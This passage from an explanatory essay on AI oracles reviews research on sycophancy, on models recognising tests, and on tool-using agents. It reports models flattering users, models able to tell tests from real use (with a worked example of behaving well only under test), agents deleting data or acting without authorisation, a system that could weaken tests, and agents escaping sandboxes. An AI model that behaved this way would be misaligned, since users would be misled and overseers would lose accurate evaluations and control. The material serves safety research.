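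But training on approval may not be the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had afterwards. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On one measure, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, all three models did worst before any fine-tuning.

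That measure is hard to interpret, because *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that it mixes how strongly an objection moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer. Still, the result suggests that removing ratings from training wouldn't eliminate sycophancy alone. Approval can also enter training indirectly. OpenAI says the example answers it uses for fine-tuning come from people or existing models, and those models may have learned from ratings.

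Sycophancy also varies with the subject. In an Anthropic count that Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, where the system has no recorded target to check its answer against.

### Telling a test from a real question

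Even a well-designed score controls only the answers it covers. Christiano's version of the counterfactual oracle therefore chooses its training questions at random from live ones, so the system can't tell which answers will be scored. Developers usually test their models on separate questions, which the models can often recognise as tests.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The researchers also compared successive models from three companies, and each company's newest model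 did best.

This can make a test misleading. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of tests and 80% of real conversations (an AUROC of 0.8). It always behaves well in conversations it classifies as tests, and misbehaves in 10% of those it classifies as real. Testers would see misbehaviour in 2% of tests, but the public would see it in 8% of real conversations. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 2% estimate more precise.

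Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures indicate how well the models can recognise tests, not how often they think about being tested unprompted. How often a model mentions a test unprompted is also a poor guide to how often it recognises one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, yet Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned a test in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that tests could be distinguished from real use by the internal activity of all six models it examined.

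The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if suspicion had been preventing misbehaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between detecting a test and behaving differently in open models, though it studied the change in behaviour closely in just one. Even a system that recognises a test needs some reason to behave differently.

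Using live questions, as Christiano proposed, would remove many of the clues. Conversations borrowed from other models are a weaker substitute. Li and colleagues found that models rated Claude's conversations as more like real use than those of other systems. The difference remained even after another model rewrote up to nine of the final messages.

### Systems that act as well as answer

Leading AI systems now search the web, run programs and edit files, so they can change the world before anyone reads an answer. This means they are no longer strictly oracles. Of the 333 real transcripts that Li and colleagues collected, 145 recorded this kind of use, mostly in coding sessions. Some showed agents deleting data or taking other unauthorised actions.

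Tools weaken all three independence assumptions. Suppose a programmer asks a system whether a piece of software passes its tests. An oracle can only predict the result, but a system that can edit files might repair the software, which changes the target, or weaken the tests, which changes the scoring. Either change also affects what the programmer asks next. The proof that honest prediction earns the highest score therefore no longer applies, even if the programmer wants the software repaired.

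Myopia also gives less protection, since a system with tools might obtain more computing power while still working on the question. Removing the tools after training would restore the narrow channel but wouldn't undo what the system had learned from using them.

Designers also cannot assume that a sealed environment will contain such a system. In 2026 several developers reported that agents under test had reached real outside systems from supposedly isolated environments. BoMAI's guarantee depends on its room staying sealed until the rewards are final, so the proof would no longer apply if there were a leak during an episode.
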